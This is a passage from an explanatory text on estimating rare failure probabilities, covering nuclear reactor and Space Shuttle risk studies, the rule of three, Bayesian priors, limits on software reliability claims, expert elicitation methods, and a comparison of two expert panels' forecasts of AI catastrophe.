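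Counting only known risks makes the calculation look accurate and is a reasonable way to check the arithmetic for the accidents the team considered. But it does not measure the full risk to people who live near a reactor, who are also exposed to accidents the team did not consider. The ratio of 10 is flawed because the first 4,000 reactor-years end at about the time of Chernobyl, and a period that ends with an accident tends to exaggerate the accident rate.

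One could also object that Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design, while Rasmussen's team analysed only two American types. That is a good reason to exclude it from a test of their figure, but the analyst would then also have to exclude the operating years of similar Soviet reactors. The worldwide rate pools very different plants, a practice Siu and colleagues object to.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of 1 loss in about 68 flights. Two losses is still a small number, but unlike the reactors, the Shuttles all had roughly the same design.

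The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that NASA's managers put the probability of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He points out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million under the managers' figure and 39% under the engineers'.

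The managers' error is weak evidence about PRA, because they did not use PRA to produce their figure. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, recounts that NASA had calculated a less than 5% chance of success for the Apollo programme. The agency's administrator feared the effect of such numbers and stopped the work. NASA later needed a figure for the Shuttle because one of the Shuttles was due to carry plutonium. A study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed on about 1 in 40 launches, but NASA set that record aside and "decided to assume" a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000.

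Estimates for the Shuttle's main engine varied just as widely. The manufacturer's engineers put the probability of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and the managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman roughly estimated how often problems that nobody had found yet would appear. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of them in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new problem in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this meant at least one new problem per 500 missions for each engine, not counting known problems that engineers had yet to solve.

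NASA returned to PRA after Challenger. Benjamin and colleagues list two limited analyses that put the risk at 1 in 131 and 1 in 234 per flight. NASA produced the second in 1998, five years before it lost Columbia. In 2009 Hamlin and colleagues estimated the risk at 1 in 85, with a 90% range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. They regard this as close agreement with the flight record, which was then two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. This is a weak test of the model because analysts built it after both accidents and included their causes. The comparison also sets an estimate for the improved Shuttle of 2009 against an average over the Shuttle's whole history.

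*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) estimates how dangerous the earlier flights had been, using the current model, which contained what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights. Hamlin changed the model to match the Shuttle's design at each of several milestones and calculated the probability of losing the vehicle and crew on that flight. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper's account of the results, which gives the probability as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce the analysis with 1 in 12 for the first flight. By either figure, the early Shuttle was about ten times as dangerous as the engineers had thought.

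If the newspaper's figures are right, NASA could have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights. It lost one, and the chance of losing one or none would have been about 25%. NASA may have been lucky, or the retrospective figures may be somewhat too high.

Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during those 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. It later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam insulation on the external fuel tank, because more foam then broke off and hit the Shuttle. A piece of this foam punctured Columbia's wing. Changes after that accident cut the risk by about 35%.

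These figures rely on hindsight, so they do not show what a good analyst could have calculated in 1986. Benjamin and colleagues tried to remove the hindsight by replacing the early probabilities of the two dangers that the accidents had revealed, booster failures and debris strikes, with the much lower present-day ones. Just before the 25th flight, the risk with hindsight was about five times the risk without it. If the risk with hindsight was 1 in 10, a detailed PRA before Challenger would have given about 1 in 50. That would have been much closer than 1 in 100,000, but still five times too low. Before the 87th flight, the risk with hindsight was still about three times the risk without it.

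Hot gas had eroded the boosters' rubber seals on several flights before it leaked past one and destroyed Challenger, so the Shuttle's programme manager, John Shannon, went too far when he told the newspaper that "there was no way to know at the time" how high the risk was. On one earlier flight, the erosion was a third of the seal's radius deep. Officials described this as a safety factor of three, because a seal in an experiment had failed only after a cut one full radius deep. Feynman objected that the design did not allow for any erosion, so the damage was a sign of danger.

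Another estimate came from earlier solid-fuel rockets, for which NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, which meant about 1 in 25 per Shuttle flight because each Shuttle had two boosters. This estimate was probably closer to the retrospective figure than a detailed PRA would have been, because the earlier rockets had often failed for reasons that nobody predicted, and the count included those failures.

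### Completeness uncertainty

The usual error bars do not include completeness uncertainty, which comes from failure paths that the analysis left out. For instance, the Shuttle's range of 1 in 59 to 1 in 123 covers only the scenarios that Hamlin and colleagues modeled, which excluded spacewalks and most work on the ground.

Analysts leave out some accident paths because they judge them negligible. Rasmussen's team considered a rupture of the steel vessel around a reactor's core and concluded that it was too unlikely to affect the total. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, complains that plant risk assessments assume these vessels cannot fail, although embrittled steel forced the Yankee Rowe plant to shut down. It also objects that the assessments assume that ageing causes no damage and that workers make far fewer mistakes than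 they do.

Lewis and colleagues accepted that no tree can be complete and that an analyst can only try to show that the omissions are small. They called an omission significant if it would at least double the total risk, and by 1978 nobody had found such an omission in the reactor study. Some of the reviewers concluded that missing accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten or more. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could show that the risk from a system as complex as a reactor was far below the limit set by experience. The later record, with a ratio of about 4, is consistent with a small factor, but it also supports von Hippel, since the true risk was much closer to that limit than the study had claimed.

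NASA knew about the boosters' seals but misjudged the danger. A badly wrong probability is not strictly an omission, but it affects the total in much the same way, and Benjamin and colleagues group both as "unknown and underappreciated" risks. They suggest adding a margin for these risks, based mainly on the history of rockets. The margin is about four times the known risk for a new system that uses unfamiliar technology and is developed under heavy time pressure by an organisation that does not put safety first. A calculated risk of 1 in 1,000 would then become 1 in 200. The margin is zero for a system that has flown at least 125 times and has a failure rate that has levelled off.

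The rockets behind these margins differed a great deal. The early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed very hurriedly, were about ten times as likely to fail as their known risks implied. The American Delta had almost no excess risk, because its designers had replaced the parts that failed on its predecessor. The margins are therefore rough, and it is unclear which rocket a reactor or a chlorine plant most resembles. Still, adding no margin for a new system means assuming that its designers have identified every way it could fail.

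Omissions matter most when the calculated probability is very small. The event tree for the chlorine plant gave a release frequency of once in 250,000 years. If the analyst had forgotten that a lorry could hit the pipe, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year, the true risk would be 26 times the calculated one. If the calculated risk had been 1 in 100 per year, the same oversight would have made the true risk only 1% higher.

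### Ranking weaknesses

Defenders of PRA reply that its main use is to find the weakest parts of a system, and that this does not require an accurate total probability. If an error makes every scenario look half as likely as it is, their ranking stays the same. The NRC took this view in 1979, when it told its staff that they could use PRA to compare accident sequences or alternative designs if the evidence for them was similar enough. Staff were not to use it to estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail unless they had adequate data.

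The Reactor Safety Study found that transients, small leaks of coolant and human errors were important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. Six months later, the accident at Three Mile Island involved all three. It began with a transient, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misunderstood what was happening. The study had also identified a check valve as the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor, and the affected plants had dealt with the problem by 1978.

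A ranking of dangers can be wrong for the same reasons as a total probability. An analyst who underestimates one danger, as NASA did with foam, will rank it too low. Even careful rankings can change when the data change. In the 2009 Shuttle analysis, a cracked turbine wheel entered the list in ninth place after Hamlin and colleagues found that its old probability had no proper basis and replaced it. A leak in the auxiliary power units fell from sixth place to fifteenth after they re-examined an earlier fire and corrected the model.

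A ranking of options is most trustworthy when the differences between them are large. Suppose the manager of the chlorine plant can afford either a third emergency pump or a separate power supply for the scrubber. With the shared supply and a β of 5%, the calculated frequency of a release is 0.000047 per year. The third pump would reduce it by about 2%, and the separate supply by about 81%. The third pump would be the better choice only if each pump failed more than six times as often as the engineer believes. The manager can therefore be fairly confident in choosing the separate supply, even with little confidence in the calculated frequency itself.

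## What can be inferred from few failures or none

A manager who distrusts calculated frequencies might look at the plant's own record instead. Suppose staff have shut the chlorine valve 1,000 times without it sticking open, and the plant has run for ten years without a release. This record limits how likely failure can plausibly be, though it does not show that failure is impossible.

### The rule of three

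Suppose the valve has the same probability p of sticking every time, and that one operation doesn't affect the next. The probability of n operations without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The analyst looks for the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

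p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 1,000 operations without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 0.003, or 1 in 333, on the probability of failure per operation. A similar bound applies to failures over time. If releases occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T years is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/T, or 0.3 per year after ten years without a release. Those ten years therefore can't rule out an average of one release every three or four years.

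Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication to remember the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on its probability at about 3/n after n trials without one. They recommend the rule for more than 30 trials. With ten trials it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

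The 95% means that if p were above the bound, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that p is 95% likely to be below the bound, which also depends on what the analyst knew beforehand. For example, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 67 per reactor-year for the roughly 200 reactor-years without a core melt before the Reactor Safety Study. That is 300 times the rate that Rasmussen's team calculated. Few engineers would have thought 1 in 67 plausible, given what they knew about how reactors work.

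### Adding a prior

Bayesian updating makes such background knowledge explicit. For a failure rate, analysts often use a gamma distribution as the prior, with a density proportional to

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

Its mean is a/b, and one can think of it as the equivalent of having already seen a failures in b years. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, the number of failures x in exposure T follows a Poisson distribution, and its likelihood is proportional to λ^x × e^(−λT). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + T in place of b. The new mean is

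(a + x) / (b + T)

An analyst who wants the prior to contribute as little as possible can use the Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5, b = 0), which gives a mean rate of (x + 0.5)/T. A flat prior (a = 1, b = 0) treats all rates as equally likely and gives (x + 1)/T. The table compares both with a prior based on two failures in ten times the exposure, such as two releases in 100 years at similar plants.

| Method | Failures per operation, after 1,000 with none | Releases per year, after ten years with none |
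|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| Flat prior (mean) | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Jeffreys prior (mean) | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Jeffreys prior (95% upper bound) | 0.0019 | 0.19 |
| Two earlier failures in ten times the exposure (mean) | 0.00018 | 0.018 |

The flat and Jeffreys priors are both meant to be neutral, but with no failures their posterior means differ by a factor of two. After 20 failures, they would differ by only 2%.

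Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts who have seen no failures should use what they already know. In their example, 167 patients had received a new dye for X-ray images without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. But an older dye had caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, so they chose a prior with that mean and a 95% chance that the new dye's rate was below 0.75%. Updating this prior with the 167 patients gave an upper bound of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the first.

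Their prior is also somewhat suspect. After 167 patients had no reactions, the mean fell by a factor of seven, from 0.15% to 0.022%, although a dye as dangerous as the old one would have had a 78% chance of producing the same record. Such weak evidence moved the estimate so far because the prior put most of its weight on values very close to zero. An analyst should check what a prior implies about records with no failures before trusting the result.

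Using the upper bound to be cautious can also understate a risk. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) considers a blood test for a rare disorder. The test had produced no false alarms in about 13,000 newborns when Smith's daughter tested positive. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the false-alarm rate, Winkler and colleagues calculate a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. That is about a third of the 5.3% they get with the mean of their posterior, 1 in 14,000.

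*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining upper bounds in fault trees and event trees compounds their pessimism. If three independent safeguards have each passed 100 tests, multiplying their upper bounds of 3% gives a probability of 27 in a million that all three fail. Multiplying their Jeffreys means of 0.5% gives about 1 in 8 million, 216 times lower. The mean is therefore the better input for such a calculation, although the bound is suitable for a claim about one safeguard.

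The prior can also come from a PRA. Atwood (2014) describes a prior whose mean is set by engineering judgement and which is otherwise as uninformative as possible. For the Reactor Safety Study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, this is approximately a gamma distribution with a = 0.5 and b = 10,000 reactor-years. The first 200 reactor-years without a core melt would have lowered the estimate by only 2%. Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have raised it to 3.5/25,000, or about 1 in 7,000. The Jeffreys prior would have given about 1 in 4,300, so the choice of prior still matters after three accidents. If neither records nor a PRA can supply a prior, analysts may ask experts for one.

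### Pooling similar systems

Records from other plants that use similar valves can help. A hierarchical model assumes that each plant has its own failure rate, drawn from a common distribution. If that distribution is a gamma, the analyst estimates its parameters a and b from all the plants together, then updates them with each plant's own record.

Suppose the pooled records give a = 2 and b = 200 years, an average of 0.01 failures per year. A plant with no failures in ten years then gets an estimate of 2/210, or 0.0095 per year. A plant with three failures in ten years gets 5/210, or 0.024, although its own record averages 0.3 per year. If the plants differed more, the analyst might find a = 0.2 and b = 20, with the same average. The two estimates would then be 0.0067 and 0.11, because the model gives more weight to each plant's own record when the plants are less alike.

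This avoids treating all plants as identical, which was Siu and colleagues' objection to simple averages. It still assumes the analyst has no reason to think this plant is better or worse than the rest. If this plant is the only one beside the sea, and salt corrodes its valves, the pooled estimate will probably be too low.

Similarity between systems is especially hard to judge for software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, find no accepted way to measure whether a program that lands an aircraft automatically resembles one that passes the pilot's commands to the wings. They also show that a good track record proves little. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and the analyst starts from a flat prior, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten,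 the chance of failure is still 1 in 12.

### Counting near misses

An accident such as a chlorine release requires several things to go wrong. A precursor is an event in which only some of them do, and precursors happen more often than accidents. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme to analyse precursors in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, mainly to estimate the combined risk from all American reactors.

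The analyst enters what went wrong at a plant into the plant's PRA and calculates the probability of core damage given those failures. According to Reyes's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event counts as a precursor if this probability, or the increase in probability caused by a faulty condition, is at least 1 in a million. The NRC calls a precursor "significant" if the figure is at least 1 in 1,000. It found 138 precursors in one ten-year period, and the latest significant one at that time was at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002.

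Most reported events do not reach the threshold. According to Hunter's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and the NRC's staff selected 24 for analysis. That October, a relief valve at the South Texas Project failed to open when operators used the switch in the control room. In *Final ASP Analysis* (2025), Hunter calculates that the faulty valve had raised the probability of core damage by 3 in a million.

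An analyst can estimate an accident rate from precursors by adding up their conditional probabilities and dividing by the exposure. Suppose the chlorine tank's normal cooling once stopped while the emergency power was dead, but the operators moved the chlorine in time. The operators fail one time in ten, and the scrubber would have had no power, so the event counts as 0.1 releases. One such event in ten years gives a rate of 0.01 per year, far above the event tree's 0.000042. The plant may have been unlucky, but the event tree implied only about a 0.4% chance of such an event in ten years, so the manager should also doubt the assumed reliability of the power supply.

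The analyst has to avoid counting the same risk twice. Suppose each loss of normal cooling counts as 0.000021 releases, its average probability of leading to one, except that losses in which the emergency cooling also fails receive the higher score. The average already includes the risk that the emergency cooling fails, so the higher scores count that risk again. On average, the total would be about twice the true rate.

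Counting precursors also depends on people reporting them and on the PRA representing the rest of the accident correctly. A model based on NASA officials' view of the Shuttle's eroded booster seals would have given that precursor a very low score.

### Making failures happen sooner

Engineers can also produce more failures. For example, they can test a seal at a high temperature, so that it wears out in weeks, and use the result to estimate its lifetime under normal conditions. The estimate assumes that heat speeds up the same process that would destroy the seal in service, rather than causing a different kind of damage. It also requires knowing how lifetime depends on temperature.

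Simulation can achieve something similar by making dangerous conditions more common than they are in reality. In importance sampling, the analyst draws scenarios from an altered distribution q instead of the real distribution p, and corrects for this by giving each failure a weight of p/q. The emergency power at the chlorine plant is dead on 1 in 5,000 demands. If it is dead in half of the simulated demands, the analyst counts each failure in those runs as 0.0004 failures. The analyst can then simulate thousands of power failures with little computation, but the weight is correct only if the 1 in 5,000 figure is correct.

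The simulator can also be wrong about what happens after the power fails. He, Fan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* that differences between simulation and reality can make tests of self-driving cars and robots understate the risk. Similar techniques can help estimate how often an AI model produces a rare harmful output.

### One failure in a billion hours

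The best-known target for very low failure rates comes from civil aviation, where catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems should occur less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend the figure as reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

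Showing by testing that a system meets the target would take impractically long. With no failures, the rule of three requires 3/T to be at most one in a billion, so T must be at least 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each carrying passengers ten hours a day without a failure, would need about 80 years to accumulate 3 billion hours.

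Engineers can sometimes estimate very low failure probabilities for hardware by testing parts separately and combining the results. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that this does not work for software, which fails because of design errors rather than wear. Their target is a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or about one in ten billion per hour. A system that just meets it would fail on average once in 1.14 million years of testing, or once in 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

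Reaching the target by fixing errors as they appear would also take too long. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one error, and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If this trend continued all the way to the target, as Butler and Finelli assumed, finding the last error that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. For the five other programs in the experiment, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

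Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing improves reliability more and more slowly because errors that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later error takes longer to find and removing it helps less. During tests of a military command system, an almost twelvefold increase in total testing time lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new error, and only further testing can show that it did not.

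Another way to estimate a very low failure rate is to calculate it from the failure rates of redundant parts, but this requires knowing how often the parts fail together. Suppose three teams write separate programs for the same task, and the system follows the majority. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail together about 3 times in 10 billion hours. But people make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for every program. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Those programs were fairly unreliable, and Butler and Finelli point out that no feasible experiment could establish independence for very reliable ones. If two programs failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of showing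 no such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit with Bayesian methods. Starting from a flat prior, they find that a system with t hours of operation and no failures has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without one. An analyst can claim more by starting with a stronger prior, but the claim then rests mostly on the prior. In one of their examples, an observer concludes after 1,000 hours without failure that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer had to put the chance at about 46% before the test.

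### Replies to the testing limit

Some engineers have concluded that they should not assign a probability to design errors. The aviation software guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini discuss took roughly this position. They prescribed good development practice and set no numerical requirement for software errors, because no available method gave enough confidence in the results. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that some people now cite their argument to defend this approach. They reply that engineers still need to know how likely a system developed this way is to fail, and that there is little evidence about how much the recommended practices help. Their objection seems right, although it does not provide an estimate of that probability.

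Another response is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not allow claims that critical software failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. This is a practical target because, by the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would be enough to support it. Separate safety equipment then has to provide the rest of the protection. But designers have not always kept to such modest targets. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system for a later British reactor design needed a failure probability of one in a billion per demand. Ladkin (2005) advises engineers to give up claims of very low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate.

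A more ambitious reply combines a complex program with a second one that is simple enough to be free of errors. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how such a design leads to a simple formula. The system can fail only if the complex program fails and the simple one contains an error, so

P(system fails) ≤ P(complex program fails) × P(simple program has an error)

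If the two probabilities are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the result is at most 1 in 10 million. The first could come from testing and the second from a mathematical proof that the simple program meets its specification. Multiplying them assumes that doubts about the two programs are unrelated, which would be false if both teams had worked from the same mistaken specification. A proof can also be wrong, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

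Even a small doubt about the argument can outweigh a very low calculated probability. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines the worst failure probability consistent with an expert's partial confidence. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. If the expert is wrong, the system might fail on every demand, so the overall failure probability could be about 1%. Evidence that rules out very high failure rates would reduce that figure, but a claim that the failure probability is one in a billion would still leave almost no room for doubt.

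Computers are much faster than they were in 1993, so engineers can run far more simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini accept this and deny that their argument implied one fixed limit for all systems. But with so many tests, the main doubt may become whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

### What the formulas assume

All of these calculations depend on conditions that a clean record cannot confirm by itself.

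- **The rate is constant.** Ten good years say little about the eleventh if the valve is wearing out. After a design change, the old record applies only as far as the old and new designs are alike.
- **The trials are independent.** If one valve works 1,000 times, that is good evidence about that valve. But if the main danger is a manufacturing defect, it amounts to a single trial of whether the factory makes sound valves.
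- **The tests resemble real use.** Suppose the valve can stick only in frost, and just 10 of the 1,000 operations took place in frost. The upper bound for a frosty day is then 26%. If the plant moves somewhere with frost on a fifth of its operating days, the bound for all operations is about 5%, rather than 0.3%.
- **Someone notices the failures.** If staff would have detected only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 0.6%.

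Ten years without an attack is harder to interpret than ten years without a leak, because the people who might attack can watch the plant and choose when to act.

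## Getting probabilities from experts

The manager of the chlorine plant also needs the probability that somebody will deliberately try to open the valve next year, and cannot get it from the plant's records. The manager can ask security experts, but they will probably give little thought to a casual question. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. Engineers also use it for equipment when they have no test data.

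### Asking the question

The analyst first defines the quantity precisely enough that somebody could later check the answer. If the question is "How likely is an attack?", each expert has to decide whether a threatening phone call counts. A better question is "What is the probability that at least one person tries to open the outlet valve next year in order to release gas?"

Next, the analyst trains the experts on practice questions with known answers. If an expert gives ten ranges and is 90% sure of each, about nine should contain the true value. Many people find that far fewer do, and learn to give wider ranges.

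The analyst then asks for a range before a best estimate, because people who start with a single number tend to stay too close to it. Suppose an expert expects between one and five break-in attempts at the plant next year, with a best estimate of two, and is 60% sure the true number will fall in that range. To compare this with other experts' answers, the analyst can stretch the range to 90% confidence by multiplying the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, which gives a range of 0.5 to 6.5.

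After giving their first answers, the experts compare their reasons. One of them may know, for example, that the plant dismissed three technicians last month. Everyone then answers again in private, so that nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public.

Finally, the analyst combines the experts' answers, and the choice of formula can change the result substantially. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, collected probabilities of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for an unintentional biological or chemical disaster, one possible precursor of existential risk. The group reported the geometric mean, 2.6%, whereas the ordinary average would have been 4.3% and the median 2%.

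### Delphi, IDEA and the classical model

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds. They give reasons for their ratings, see what the others wrote, and may revise their ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) says that this reduces the pressure to conform or defer to high-status colleagues, and removes disagreements caused only by different understandings of a definition. Agreement after three rounds is not evidence that the experts are right, since they may all be relying on the same mistaken paper.

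The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) relies more on discussion among the experts. Each expert looks into the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the range contains the true value. The group then discusses how their estimates differ, and each expert privately gives a second estimate. Analysts usually average the second estimates with equal weights.

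Roger Cooke's classical model, from 1991, gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson, 2015) explains that the experts answer about ten "seed" questions from their field along with the questions of interest. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or will soon. An analyst can combine the model with either of the other methods, for example by running an IDEA discussion and then weighting the final estimates.

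### Weighting experts by their answers

For each seed question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. The analyst compares these expected shares p with the observed shares s by calculating

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of seed questions. A chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom then turns the result into a p-value, which is the calibration score. It is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, from a study of invasive fish, gives the same interpretation.

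Calibration alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so the analyst multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Suppose three security experts answer ten seed questions for the chlorine plant:

| Expert | True values below range, in lower part, in upper part, above range | Calibration | Information (assumed) | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
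| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 81% |
| B | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 2.0 | 0.028 | 3% |
| C | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 16% |

B's ranges were the narrowest but missed half the true values. C's ranges contained every true value, but only because they were so wide. The manager now asks how likely it is that an intruder could force the valve's lock in under ten minutes, and A, B and C answer 40%, 5% and 50%. The combined probability is 32% with equal weights and 41% with performance weights, which give B's answer very little weight.

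In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies conducted between 2006 and 2015. Performance weights did better in all but one. However, that comparison favors performance weights because it tests them on the same seed questions used to set them. When Colson and Cooke set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of performance weights doing better in at least 26 studies would be about 0.001.

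So the advantage appears to be real, but smaller than the first comparison suggested. Some earlier tests on held-out questions had found no consistent advantage, and critics doubt that it justifies the work of writing good seed questions. The experts' ranges are useful either way. *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 530 experts' answers to 580 questions and found that combining the experts' full distributions and taking the median of the result gave more accurate predictions than combining their individual medians.

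Seed questions, which test experts against known answers, are hard to find for rare events. Ten questions can reveal that an expert's ranges are too narrow, but they can't show whether events the expert rates at 1 in 1,000 really happen that rarely. By the rule of three, showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 cases with that rating, with the event occurring in none of them. For attacks, an expert may also be well calibrated on questions about locks but have no idea what a dismissed technician intends to do.

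### Forecasts of politics and conflict

The best evidence on whether experts can predict what people will do comes from politics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on forecasts he collected from 284 experts over about two decades. On average, the experts' forecasts were less accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue.

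Later results were more encouraging. In a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues identified "superforecasters", people who were consistently much more accurate than other participants. Training in probability and working in teams both improved accuracy. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites Tetlock's and Mellers's work as evidence that trained forecasters forecast more accurately than the general population.

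But those questions were mostly about the following months. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up a later tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute, acknowledges that superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range geopolitical questions, and that there is little evidence about their accuracy over decades or on AI. A forecaster predicting next month's fighting in a country can also start from last month's, but the manager of a plant that has never been attacked has no similar record to start from. People disagree about whether experts can give meaningful probabilities for a particular attack.

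### Two panels on AI catastrophe

AI catastrophe combines these difficulties, because it has never happened and may depend on both malfunctions and attackers. Two recent expert panels seem to disagree widely about its probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Saeri and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, report a probability of at least 10% by 2030 for 18 of 24 categories of AI risk.

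| | Forecasting Research Institute | MIT and Queensland |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation |
| Cause | AI directly | Each of 24 overlapping categories |
| Experts | A standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers | 272 international experts, each rating risks within their expertise |
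| Figure reported | Median | Mean |
| Result by 2030 | 0.3% | 21.5% for the highest category, at least 10% for 18 |

Most of the gap probably comes from the difference in thresholds. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, while the MIT team's threshold is one million deaths and can also be met without any deaths, for example by $100 billion in financial losses. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, so five such years would exceed that amount, although only losses caused by AI would count. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions". This is misleading because the experts could have been thinking of financial losses or a collapse of democracy.

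The Institute's own panel gives much higher probabilities when the threshold is lower. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, roughly 50 times the 0.3% for the larger catastrophe. (Medians don't multiply exactly, so this is only a rough figure.)

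This 16% is close to the MIT panel's estimates, but the disagreement remains. The 16% covers every kind of AI harm and requires only 50 deaths, while the MIT panel gave 21.5% to one category alone. Some of the MIT team's categories, such as inequality and environmental harm, include slow damage that might not count under the Institute's question about a single event.

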